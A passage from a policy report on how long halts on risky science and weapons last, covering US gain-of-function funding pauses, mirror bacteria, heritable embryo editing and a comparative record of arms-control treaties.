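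In 2016 NIH staff decided that the pause did not cover a project that later became notorious. Under an NIH grant, EcoHealth Alliance, an American group, was studying bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH staff let the work continue on condition that the group stop and report if its viruses became unexpectedly stronger. NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which the group disputed. The viruses in that work were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it. Still, oversight in this case depended heavily on how the funding agency interpreted the definition of research covered by the pause, and on the grantee's willingness to report results against its own interest.

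### The pause of 2025 and the policy that followed

COVID-19 turned a specialist dispute into a political one. After several years of review, the Biden administration issued a broader oversight policy in 2024. Universities had prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Donald Trump signed an order to replace the policy.

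The administration argued that earlier rules had lacked enforcement and transparency, and the history of the 2017 panel gives some support to that criticism. In *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House also said that laboratory accidents had "likely" caused COVID-19. The pandemic's origin remains disputed, and many scientists think the virus came from animals.

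Trump's order suspended federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research at least until the new policy was complete. The University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* explains that in June 2025 NIH told everyone it funded to search their work, including unfunded collaborations, for such projects.

NIH staff and leaders then disagreed over who should apply the definition. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed projects that might fall under the order, judged that some did not, and shortened the list. The agency's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list. In a statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that the staff had "inappropriately" made an assessment. Pausing every listed project before assessing it is cautious, but it also stops harmless work until the assessment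 is done.

The new policy was due within 120 days, by 2 September 2025. The government dated it 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and released it eight days later. Its adoption did not end the pause. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) continues the suspension until agencies have issued guidance on applying the policy and set up a single review body. The review body was due by 18 October 2026. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance in one section and 180 days in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027.

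NIH is working to the earlier date. It promises in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) to lift the suspension on flagged projects as soon as the guidance and the review body exist. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of federal research rules with entries up to 16 November, still showed the guidance as pending. It is unclear whether NIH published it the next day.

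Much of the research will not resume when the suspension lifts. The policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, with no end date, while research that might turn out to be dangerous can get federal money after the review body has examined it. For the dangerous research, a conditional moratorium will therefore give way to a permanent funding ban, though the White House science office must re-examine the policy at least every four years. The 2014 pause, by contrast, led to case-by-case decisions about the same sort of work.

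The ban covers research likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat, if the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Like the general-purpose criterion in the Biological Weapons Convention, the ban does not depend on a fixed list of germs, which leaves much to judgement. Reviewers must also weigh a project's value for developing medicines against its possible harms, so scientists may struggle to know in advance whether an experiment is banned.

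Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. In *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), the Chinese news site Huxiu quotes him alongside Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, who believes the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. According to Huxiu, the pause that began in 2025 stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics find tuberculosis an odd main target for a rule against pandemics, since it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

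The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, warned that shutting down such broad categories of work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). His proposal would address accidents more directly than a funding ban does, but it would not satisfy those who think some experiments are too dangerous for even the best-run laboratory.

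The new policy has stronger enforcement than its predecessors. Institutions must certify their proposals under penalty of law, and the "independent third-party review body" may audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared harmless. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The review body must publish its recommendations each year, which should make it less secretive than the 2017 panel. It is less independent than its name implies, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials will sit on it.

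Privately funded research is the largest gap. Institutions that take federal life sciences money must look for dangerous work paid for by others and report it each year, but the policy only encourages companies and institutes without such money to follow similar procedures. Trump's order had also called for a strategy within 180 days, by November 2025, on research without federal funding. The July 2026 policy assigned the question to a working group and acknowledged that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. The policy does not cover foreign laboratories that use no American money, though the government says it wants the research to end worldwide.

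The same gap appears in the companion rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which a company could use to build a virus. These rules will require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen their orders but do not cover other customers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close that gap with an existing text.

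A separate proposal addresses accidents, the worry behind the 2014 pause. In August 2026 NIH published a draft biosafety policy that would replace its recombinant DNA guidelines and extend its oversight to a wider range of hazardous research. The public comment period closed in October, and Harvard Medical School still listed the draft as under consideration in November.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. They feared that immune systems would fail to recognise such bacteria, which might then spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. Their proposed moratorium has a demanding ending condition, which is compelling evidence that a mirror organism would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They did not object to research on individual mirror molecules,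 some of which may make useful drugs. In 2025, a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations science and culture agency, called for a precautionary global moratorium. The American government went further in July 2026 and included the creation of mirror organisms in its ban on federal funding, which has no end date. No government had passed a law against the work by September 2026, according to Huxiu, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was justified yet. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal, which counts in the moratorium's favour. But the group thought that building one was at least a decade away, so nobody has yet had to forgo an experiment that was ready to run.

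## Heritable genome editing: a voluntary moratorium, a yearly funding ban and permanent laws

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo and then starting a pregnancy, so that the child could pass the change on to later generations. Most specialists want to delay both this and the creation of mirror bacteria, but one scientist has already carried out heritable editing. Scientists have declared a conditional moratorium on it and proposed fixed-term ones, the US Congress renews a one-year funding ban, and dozens of countries have permanent bans.

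| Restriction | How long it lasts | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Summit statement, 2015 | Until the safety questions are resolved and society broadly agrees | Nobody legally |
| Call in *Nature*, 2019 | A fixed term, perhaps five years | Nobody; no government adopted it |
| Call by three gene therapy societies, 2025 | Ten years | Nobody legally |
| American spending clause, since 2015 | One fiscal year at a time | The drug regulator, and through it anyone who needs its permission |
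| Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, 1997 | No end date | The European countries that ratified it, 29 by 2019 |
| National bans | Mostly no end date | People in more than 70 countries |

### Editing a patient and editing an embryo

Doctors already edit the DNA in patients' cells. In 2023 American regulators approved a treatment for sickle cell disease that uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and in 2025 doctors in Philadelphia changed a single letter of DNA in a baby's liver cells to treat a dangerous metabolic disorder. If such an edit goes wrong, it may harm the patient but is very unlikely to affect their descendants. But an edit to a newly fertilised egg can end up in every cell of the body, including the eggs or sperm, and so can be inherited.

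Standard CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA at a chosen point and leaves the cell to repair the break, which human embryos do poorly. In 2020 a team led by Dieter Egli, a geneticist at Columbia University, tried to repair a gene that causes blindness. The repair failed in about half the embryos, and some lost the entire chromosome, according to The New York Times (2026).

The result is also hard to check. CRISPR often edits only some of an embryo's cells, producing a mosaic. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and those may look fine even if others have problems.

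Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease do not need editing, because they can create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test them and choose a healthy one. The best medical case for editing is for couples whose every embryo would inherit the disease, but there are very few of them. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year might benefit. A 2020 report by the American and British science academies estimated that India might have up to 200 such couples for one blood disorder, and sub-Saharan Africa thousands for sickle cell disease.

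### The summit statement of 2015

In April 2015 researchers in China reported the first attempt to edit human embryos. The embryos they used could not have developed into babies. That December the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, chaired the organising committee.

The organisers in effect declared a conditional moratorium, though they avoided the word. They concluded that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with pregnancies until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. They wanted laboratory research to continue and asked for regular reviews of the subject.

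The moratorium's ending condition was even vaguer than the one in 1974. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether society agreed, and it is not obvious how anyone would. A 2020 Pew Research Center survey found that majorities in all 20 countries it covered supported editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. But in 16 of those countries, a majority also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, Undark reports. Advocates and opponents could therefore both cite the survey as evidence of a consensus.

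The condition of broad consensus also began to weaken. In 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that trials for serious diseases might one day be permissible under strict oversight, and it did not require such consensus.

### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A third child was born the next year. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV depend on to enter cells.

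The children had little to gain from the editing. Their fathers had HIV, but clinics can already prevent a father from passing the virus to his child by washing the sperm. He Jiankui's own data showed that the edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people, and that one twin still had a working copy of the gene. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) notes that there is no proof the experiment worked. He Jiankui told The New York Times in January 2026 that the three children were healthy, but nobody has independently examined them.

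Chinese government rules from 2003 forbade what He Jiankui did, but they carried no criminal penalty. Prosecutors therefore charged him with illegal medical practice (Mullin, 2025, *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*). A court in Shenzhen found that his team had forged ethics documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. In 2021, China made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

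The pressures that restrained biologists in 1974 had little effect on He Jiankui. The recombinant DNA researchers mostly depended on one funder and on each other's good opinion, whereas He raised his own money. He also seems to have expected acclaim, since he had hired a publicist and recorded videos for the announcement. Several American scientists knew of his plans beforehand and some objected, but none of them warned the public, and the 2015 statement had not designated anyone for them to report to.

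He Jiankui broke the voluntary moratorium within three years, but the reaction probably made the norm stronger. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and his prison sentence showed others what they risked. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he wanted to implant edited embryos but would ask for permission first. The Russian health ministry called the idea premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. Nobody has announced another birth from an edited embryo since He's experiment.

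### Five years, then ten

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a fixed-term global moratorium, suggesting five years. Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 pause, signed the call, as did two pioneers of CRISPR. Governments would pledge to allow no pregnancies from edited embryos during the moratorium. Each country could then set its own policy, but only after giving public notice of its plans, consulting other countries for perhaps two years, explaining its reasons and establishing that its people broadly agreed. Laboratory research could continue throughout.

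This design was more careful than that of the 2015 statement. The halt would end on a set date, so no committee could prolong it indefinitely, but a country could not start using the technique immediately afterward. Each country would also make its own decision, so worldwide consensus was not needed.

No government adopted the plan. If every government had, the five years would have ended in 2024, with embryo editing still unsafe. When a third summit met in London in 2023, its organisers proposed no time limit and said that nobody had shown the technique to be safe and that the policy debate was unfinished.

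On 27 May 2025, three bodies that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium, twice as long as the one previously proposed. *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, 2025) also calls for stronger national laws, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and restrictions on access to the equipment and materials. Bruce Levine, a former president of one of the societies, said that researchers lacked the tools to make embryo editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years".

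The three groups have an interest here because their members develop treatments for living patients, and another scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in those treatments. The safety argument holds regardless of that interest, and researchers who edit embryos largely agree with it.

It is less clear whether the groups want a fixed term. When they reaffirmed their position in November 2025, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, they said this time that heritable editing must remain off-limits until there is robust governance, a compelling medical need and evidence of safety across several generations, including data from monkeys. Macaques take about four years to mature, so a study of three generations would outlast the ten-year term. Taken literally, this is a conditional moratorium of at least ten years.

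### The American spending clause

Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people in the United States must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. Since December 2015, Congress has included a clause in the FDA's yearly funding law that forbids the agency to spend money on acknowledging applications for research that deliberately creates or alters a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. The clause also treats any such application as never received.

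The clause works because, under its second part, the FDA legally never receives the application. If Congress had only cut off the money for reviewing applications, a company could have applied, waited 30 days and started a trial. With no application received, the 30 days never begin, and a trial without FDA permission is illegal.

The clause first appeared in a House bill in June 2015, two months after the Chinese embryo experiment. Reardon (2015), in *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*, reports that the bill would also have required a committee that included religious experts to review a report on embryos with three genetic parents. Mitochondrial replacement creates such embryos, using a donor's egg to avoid certain inherited diseases. The clause also blocks this technique, which Britain legalised in 2015 and where doctors have since reported eight births.

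The funding ban is legally a one-year moratorium that its supporters must renew each time, but in practice the burden falls on opponents, because each year's bill starts from the text of the last one. In May 2019 a House subcommittee deliberately left the clause out of its draft, and people noticed. Darnovsky (2019), in *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification*, objected that Congress was about to drop the barrier only months after He Jiankui's announcement. The full committee restored the clause in June.

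NPR (2025) reported that some observers expected the Trump administration to be more sympathetic to embryo editing, given its dislike of regulation and its support for IVF. But the clause blocking it has survived so far, as section 734 of the fiscal 2027 funding bill that the House passed on 4 June 2026 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). For the block to continue through the fiscal year that began on 1 October, the clause has to be in the final spending law or in a stopgap that extends the previous year's terms.

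The clause does not cover laboratory work. A separate law from 1996 bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, but private funders may pay for it.

### The Oviedo Convention and national bans

The Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which countries began signing in Oviedo, Spain, in 1997, is the only binding treaty on heritable genome editing. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to introduce "any modification in the genome of any descendants". Because the rule depends on the aim, it allows a cancer treatment that happens to damage a patient's sperm but prohibits editing an embryo to give a child healthy genes.

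The treaty has no end date, but a party can leave on three months' notice. It also provides for reviews in light of new science. After He Jiankui's experiment, the Council's bioethics committee re-examined Article 13 and decided not to change it. Darnovsky counted 29 ratifications in 2019. Germany and Britain never signed, but their own laws forbid pregnancies from edited embryos.

The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that opposes heritable editing, said in a 2026 newsletter that over 70 countries have bans. The most careful count is a 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues, who found policies on embryos or genetic modification in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited heritable editing, including five that allowed exceptions. Some of the prohibitions are guidelines, not laws, and China's old rules showed that a guideline may have little force in court.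 As of November 2026, no country had a law that explicitly permitted heritable editing, according to Wits University.

South Africa almost looked like an exception. Its 2024 health research guidelines included a section on heritable editing, but the national ethics council withdrew that section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient groups asked for wider consultation. A national dialogue in October 2026 reached no decision. South African lawyers still disagree about whether a law against reproductive cloning also covers editing. Leaving the question unsettled gives a company more room than explicitly permitting editing would, because nobody has to vote for it.

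### Companies that want to edit embryos

For several years after He went to prison, almost nobody openly proposed to repeat his experiment. Then, in August 2025, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR about a company then called Manhattan Project, the first to announce such plans publicly. She said she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency". The company, renamed Manhattan Genomics, campaigned to revise the spending clause and closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Tie then started Origin Genomics, which hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

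Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, backs a second company, Preventive. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington argues in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* that correcting a few cells in an embryo is easier than correcting billions in an adult already harmed by disease. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, advertises an interest in intelligence and height.

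Some of these companies have looked at working abroad. Preventive has reportedly considered the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries whose bans have exceptions. Bootstrap Bio's co-founder has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Max Berry, the co-founder of another company, told a conference in Berkeley in June 2025 that with enough money someone could probably implant edited embryos overseas within 12 to 24 months. Origin Genomics has promised to work only in the United States.

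Patents are a less familiar obstacle. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses base editing and prime editing, the two newer techniques these companies would most like to use, and told Undark that its written licences forbid using them to modify the human germline. A patent holder can enforce that restriction in court and does not have to renew it every year, as Congress does with its funding ban. But patents expire, and they apply only in the countries that granted them.

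### The Columbia experiments

Base editing changes one letter of DNA and nicks only one strand, so the cell does not have to repair a break through both strands. On 1 June 2026 Egli's team posted results from using it on human embryos. None of the embryos was intended for a pregnancy.

Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and a pair of genes involved in making haemoglobin. When they injected the editor as a protein, 61% of the 77 cells they sequenced had the change in both copies of PCSK9, 23% in one copy and 16% in neither. They found no large deletions at the target sites, and the two chromosomes they targeted were intact in all 117 cells they examined. Standard CRISPR often broke these chromosomes when used at the same sites. About a third of the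 embryos reached the stage at which clinics usually transfer them.

The errors were serious too. The team checked nine embryos for mosaicism and found it in seven. The guide molecule for the haemoglobin genes led the editor to at least 11 wrong places in the genome, and the editor changed one of them almost as often as the intended site. The guide for PCSK9 was far more accurate. When the team injected the editor as RNA instead of protein, none of the 19 embryos got past the first few cell divisions. Jerabek and colleagues called clinical use "premature".

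The results looked worse when *Nature* published the study on 9 September. Large deletions did occur after base editing, though much less often than with CRISPR, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). This undercuts the preprint's title and much of the excitement in June. Egli now says that embryos cannot be edited safely and that the study should discourage anyone from trying it in a clinic.

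Experts had already disagreed about the preprint. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon who advises Preventive but had no part in the study, told The New York Times that the method was "promising". Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, accused the team of giving "baby improvers" a manual, and argued that screening embryos was safer than a technique whose risks nobody could fully remove. The biologist Alexis Komor says that "the cat's out of the bag" in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

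#### Why laboratory work is legal

The moratorium allows experiments like Columbia's, as long as nobody starts a pregnancy. Researchers have good reasons for doing them. In 2026, a Cambridge team used base editing to show that human embryos need a gene called NANOG to develop. The University of Cambridge says this work could eventually help to improve IVF. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be illegal in Britain. Paul Knoepfler, a stem cell biologist, has long argued for a moratorium on heritable editing, but he opposes a ban on laboratory work (*New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler 2026).

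The line between research and reproductive use is easy to draw, because transferring an embryo to a womb is a distinct act, but the two are harder to keep apart in practice. Nucleus Genomics, which screens embryos for disease and predicts traits such as height and intelligence, will fund the next stage of Egli's research, and one of its executives co-wrote the preprint. If that work solves the mosaic problem, it will remove the main practical reason that nobody has repeated He's experiment. But a total ban would also have prevented Egli from finding the deletions.

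### How long should a halt last?

People who want an end date usually stress what researchers do not yet know. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, ask for a moratorium of at least ten years, citing the lack of medical need, the unproven safety and the unsettled ethics. A fixed term can also unite people who disagree about whether embryo editing is ever acceptable, since none of them has to give up their position. Its weakness is that nobody can forecast how fast the science will advance. Amato thought in June 2025 that the technique would be ready in three to five years, while the three societies estimated that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade.

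Supporters of a permanent ban reply that better technique would not answer their objections. *The Guardian* argued in an editorial, summarised by the Center for Genetics and Society, that medical uses are too close to made-to-order children for regulation to keep the two apart. Berry's talk in Berkeley supports this worry, since his slide described germline modification as "only for enhancement" because screening already takes care of nearly all the diseases. Ben Hurlbut, the historian who has criticised Asilomar's legacy, fears that parents would feel obliged to edit, for example to spare a child racial discrimination by changing its skin colour.

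This argument is strong against editing for traits but weaker in the case of the rare couples who have no healthy embryos to choose from. The danger of designed children may also be more distant than both sides suppose, because traits such as intelligence involve hundreds or thousands of genes, and Egli doubts that anyone could safely change more than about five in one embryo.

Some people who oppose any moratorium also do not want edited babies now. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, did not sign the 2019 call for a moratorium. She preferred strict regulation and worried that a moratorium offered no route to responsible use. Baltimore, who had long resisted rigid rules for a fast-moving science, did not sign either. Their objections apply more to an open-ended halt than to the 2019 plan, which set an end date and the steps a country should take afterward. In October 2026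 two bioethicists, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, called for enforceable international standards, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

Others object on principle. The South African law professor Donrich Thaldar argues that heritable editing falls within the constitutional right to make one's own reproductive choices, so the state would have to justify restricting it. The state could easily do so at present, because the child bears the risk and cannot consent. Thaldar's argument would be stronger if the technique became safe. More recently, the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan have argued that ways of reversing an edit would undermine the traditional case for prohibition, which rests partly on the change being permanent (summarised in *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical*,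 2026). But reversal would not undo harm to the first child, and removing the edit from later generations could mean intervening in their cells too.

The strongest practical argument against waiting is the suffering of families who could use embryo editing, but so far few of them are asking for it. The patient groups Undark surveyed in June 2026 were not pursuing it, and many had ethical doubts about it. The groups were working on embryo screening, treatments for living patients, and access to both.

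## Which restrictions held, and why

The restrictions described so far have a mixed record, both in compliance and in how they ended.

| Restriction | Type | In force | Who was bound | Verification | Seriously tested? | How it ended or stands | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon bombing, 1899 | Fixed-term moratorium | Five years | Parties at war with each other | None | No | Lapsed | Held, untested |
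| Balloon bombing, 1907 | Conditional moratorium | Since 1907 | Few major powers | None | No | In force on paper | Irrelevant in practice |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Permanent ban | Since 1900 | Parties at war with each other | None | Yes | Never renounced | Failed |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Permanent ban | Since 1900 | Parties, now arguably all states | None | Somewhat | In force | Mostly held |
| Gas and germs in war, 1925 | Permanent ban | Since 1928 | Parties | None | Yes | In force | Held mainly between armed rivals |
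| Battleships, 1922 | Fixed-term limits, then open-ended | 1923–36 | Five naval powers | Own observation | Yes | Japan gave notice | Held for battleships |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Fixed-term moratorium, then open-ended | 1958–61 | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | None | Yes | Soviet Union resumed testing | Held for a year, then broke |
| Nuclear tests above ground, in space and under water, 1963 | Permanent ban | Since 1963 | Parties, not France or China | Remote detection | Yes | In force | Held |
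| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1968 | 25-year term, then permanent ban | Since 1970 | Most states | Inspections | Yes | Permanent since 1995; North Korea left | Mostly held |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Permanent limits | 1972–2002 | United States, Soviet Union/Russia | Own observation | Yes | United States withdrew | Did not hold |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Permanent ban | Since 1975 | 189 parties | None | Yes | In force | Failed in the Soviet Union, held widely elsewhere |
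| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Conditional moratorium | Seven months | Scientists, voluntarily | None | Briefly | Lifted at Asilomar | Held |
| Nuclear tests, 1990s | Fixed-term moratoria, then open-ended | Since 1991–96 | Five nuclear powers | Seismic network, built later | Somewhat | In place | Held for large tests |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Permanent ban | Since 1998 | 111 parties | None | Lightly | In force | Held |
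| Landmines, 1997 | Permanent ban | Since 1999 | About 160 states | Self-reporting | Yes | Five states left | Failed for those five, mostly held elsewhere |
| Long-range nuclear forces, 2010 | Fixed-term limits | 2011–26 | United States, Russia | Inspections until 2020 | Yes | Expired | Limits largely held |
| Bird flu transmission, 2012 | Fixed-term, then conditional moratorium | One year | Flu researchers, voluntarily | None | Briefly | Lifted country by country | Held |
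| Pathogen funding, 2014 | Conditional moratorium | 2014–17 | American-funded laboratories | Review by funders | Little | Replaced by a review policy | Held |
| Pathogen funding, 2025 | Conditional moratorium | Since May 2025 | American-funded laboratories | Review by funders | Not yet | Giving way to a permanent funding ban | Too early to say |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Conditional moratorium | Since 2024 | Scientists, voluntarily | None | No | In place | Untested |
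| Edited babies, summit statement | Conditional moratorium | Since 2015 | Nobody legally | None | Yes | Still widely observed | Broke once |
| Edited babies, American spending clause | One-year moratorium | Since 2015 | Anyone needing the drug regulator's permission | Trial applications | Not yet | Renewed each year so far | Held |
| Edited babies, national bans | Mostly permanent bans | Various | People in over 70 countries | Ordinary policing | Rarely | In force | Mostly held |

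Some of these verdicts are debatable. The naval treaty counts as having held for battleships because Japan gave the required notice and ended it on the earliest date the text allowed. The missile defence treaty counts as not having held, although the American withdrawal was lawful, because the Soviet Union had already broken it and the United States then left a commitment with no end date. New START's limits count as having largely held because the only suspected excess was small and unconfirmed. The Biological Weapons Convention gets a split verdict because the Soviet breach lasted 17 years but most other parties seem to have complied. The 1958 test moratorium outlasted the one year Eisenhower had offered, but the open-ended halt that followed collapsed. The summit statement on edited babies was not legally binding, but He Jiankui did exactly what it had called irresponsible. The verdict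 on the 1990s test moratoria covers only large tests, because nobody can rule out tiny ones.

### Time to fail

Temporary restrictions have a better record here than permanent ones, mostly because they had less time to fail. The ban on gas shells took effect in 1900, and nobody broke it until the First World War. A five-year version, like the balloon ban, would have lapsed in 1905 and counted as a success. No country left the landmine ban until 2025, so a 25-year version would have expired before any member left. The summit statement on edited babies also held for its first seven months, the full length of the recombinant DNA moratorium.

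Comparing restrictions of the same type removes some of this distortion. The bans on gas shells and expanding bullets were both permanent, as were the bans on biological weapons and blinding lasers. Governments began the nuclear test moratoria of 1958 and 1991 as one-year halts. Scientists made the moratoria on recombinant DNA and embryo editing conditional. In each pair, one restriction held much better than the other, so something other than duration must explain the difference.

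These pairs show that other causes can outweigh duration, but they don't rule out an effect of duration. Testing for one would require comparing restrictions that differ in little besides duration. The balloon and gas bans of 1899 come closest, and by 1915 armies were using both aerial bombs and gas.

### Value to whoever is tempted

Military value explains well why the two bans from 1899 fared differently, since gas seemed to offer much more than expanding bullets did. Scharre and Lamberth extend the comparison to the Second World War, when all the major powers had stocks of gas but hardly used it against each other. Treaties banned gas in both wars, but by 1939 governments knew that it would not decide battles and that an enemy would reply in kind, neither of which their commanders had known in 1915. Whether a ban holds therefore depends on how useful a government thinks the weapon is,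 and that can change while the weapon stays the same.

Two governments can also disagree about the value of the same weapon at the same time. American reviewers in 1969 saw little use for germ weapons in a country with nuclear arms. The Soviet Union, which also had nuclear arms, spent the next two decades building germ weapons. This makes it hard to predict from a weapon's value whether a restriction will hold.

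Very valuable technologies can stall when the people who decide whether to use them have little to gain. AI Impacts, a research group that collects cases of stalled technologies, includes vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. Its very rough estimate is that avoiding these trials during the COVID-19 pandemic led to the loss of between $1 trillion and $10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives. The ethics boards that review such trials would take the blame if a volunteer died and would get little credit for lives saved.

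The reverse happened with embryo editing. The couples in He Jiankui's experiment stood to gain almost nothing medically, but He expected fame.

### Detection and what it costs

Comparing the bans on biological weapons and blinding lasers is a poor test of whether detection matters. A stock of germs is much easier to hide than mass blinding, but the bans differ in other ways too. The laser protocol permits stockpiles, so a secret stockpile like the Soviet Union's would not breach it. The Soviet Union also wanted germ weapons much more than the United States wanted blinding lasers, so the difference in compliance could be due to demand rather than detection.

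The ability to detect violations is not a general explanation for which restrictions held, because some of the worst breaches were public, including the German gas attack of 1915 and the Soviet return to nuclear testing in 1961.

Detection has a clearer effect on what governments agree to ban in the first place. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests.

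Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a model of why such gaps are hard to close. One state could arm secretly while the other watches for signs of it. If the watching state relies on its own spies and satellites, and one ignores the discount on future gains, a deal is possible when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a state's secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that its rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is what the cheating state gains by having the new weapon instead of being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which the rival can use to reward compliance. With invented numbers, if λ is 0.2, S is 10, k is 1 and G is 30, then τ must be at least 37.5%. If G rises to 50, τ must be at least 87.5%, so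 the rival has to watch more closely when a state could gain more by cheating.

If spies and satellites cannot monitor a state well enough to catch cheating, that state can let inspectors in. But if inspectors learn too much that would help an attacker, the other state would do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to catch cheating but not enough to endanger the inspected state. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both requirements, so the two sides keep arming even though both would save by stopping. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection did not endanger the inspected state, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

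"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" tests its model against records from three settings: the great powers between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq after 1990. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the wars, governments could track each other's battleships through spies and newspapers, because shipyards took years to build them in the open. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. British officials resisted inspection partly because they did not want France to discover how little equipment Britain had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

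In Iraq, the office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspections thorough enough to prove that Iraq had disarmed would therefore have exposed his security arrangements. In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators avoided a similar problem with medium-range missiles by agreeing on a sensor at a factory exit that could detect a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

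The records fit the model well, though the three settings are not a random sample. The model explains why rivals fail to agree better than it explains why agreements end. Japan, for example, left the naval treaty because it wanted a bigger fleet, not because it feared inspectors. The model also doesn't apply to scientists who pause their own work, since none of them expects the others to attack.

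*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) applies similar reasoning to 24 weapon technologies. It rates each by how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and civilian industry use it. When a technology was widely used and its military uses were hard to tell from its civilian ones, states almost never managed to control it. Biotechnology has both features, which helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

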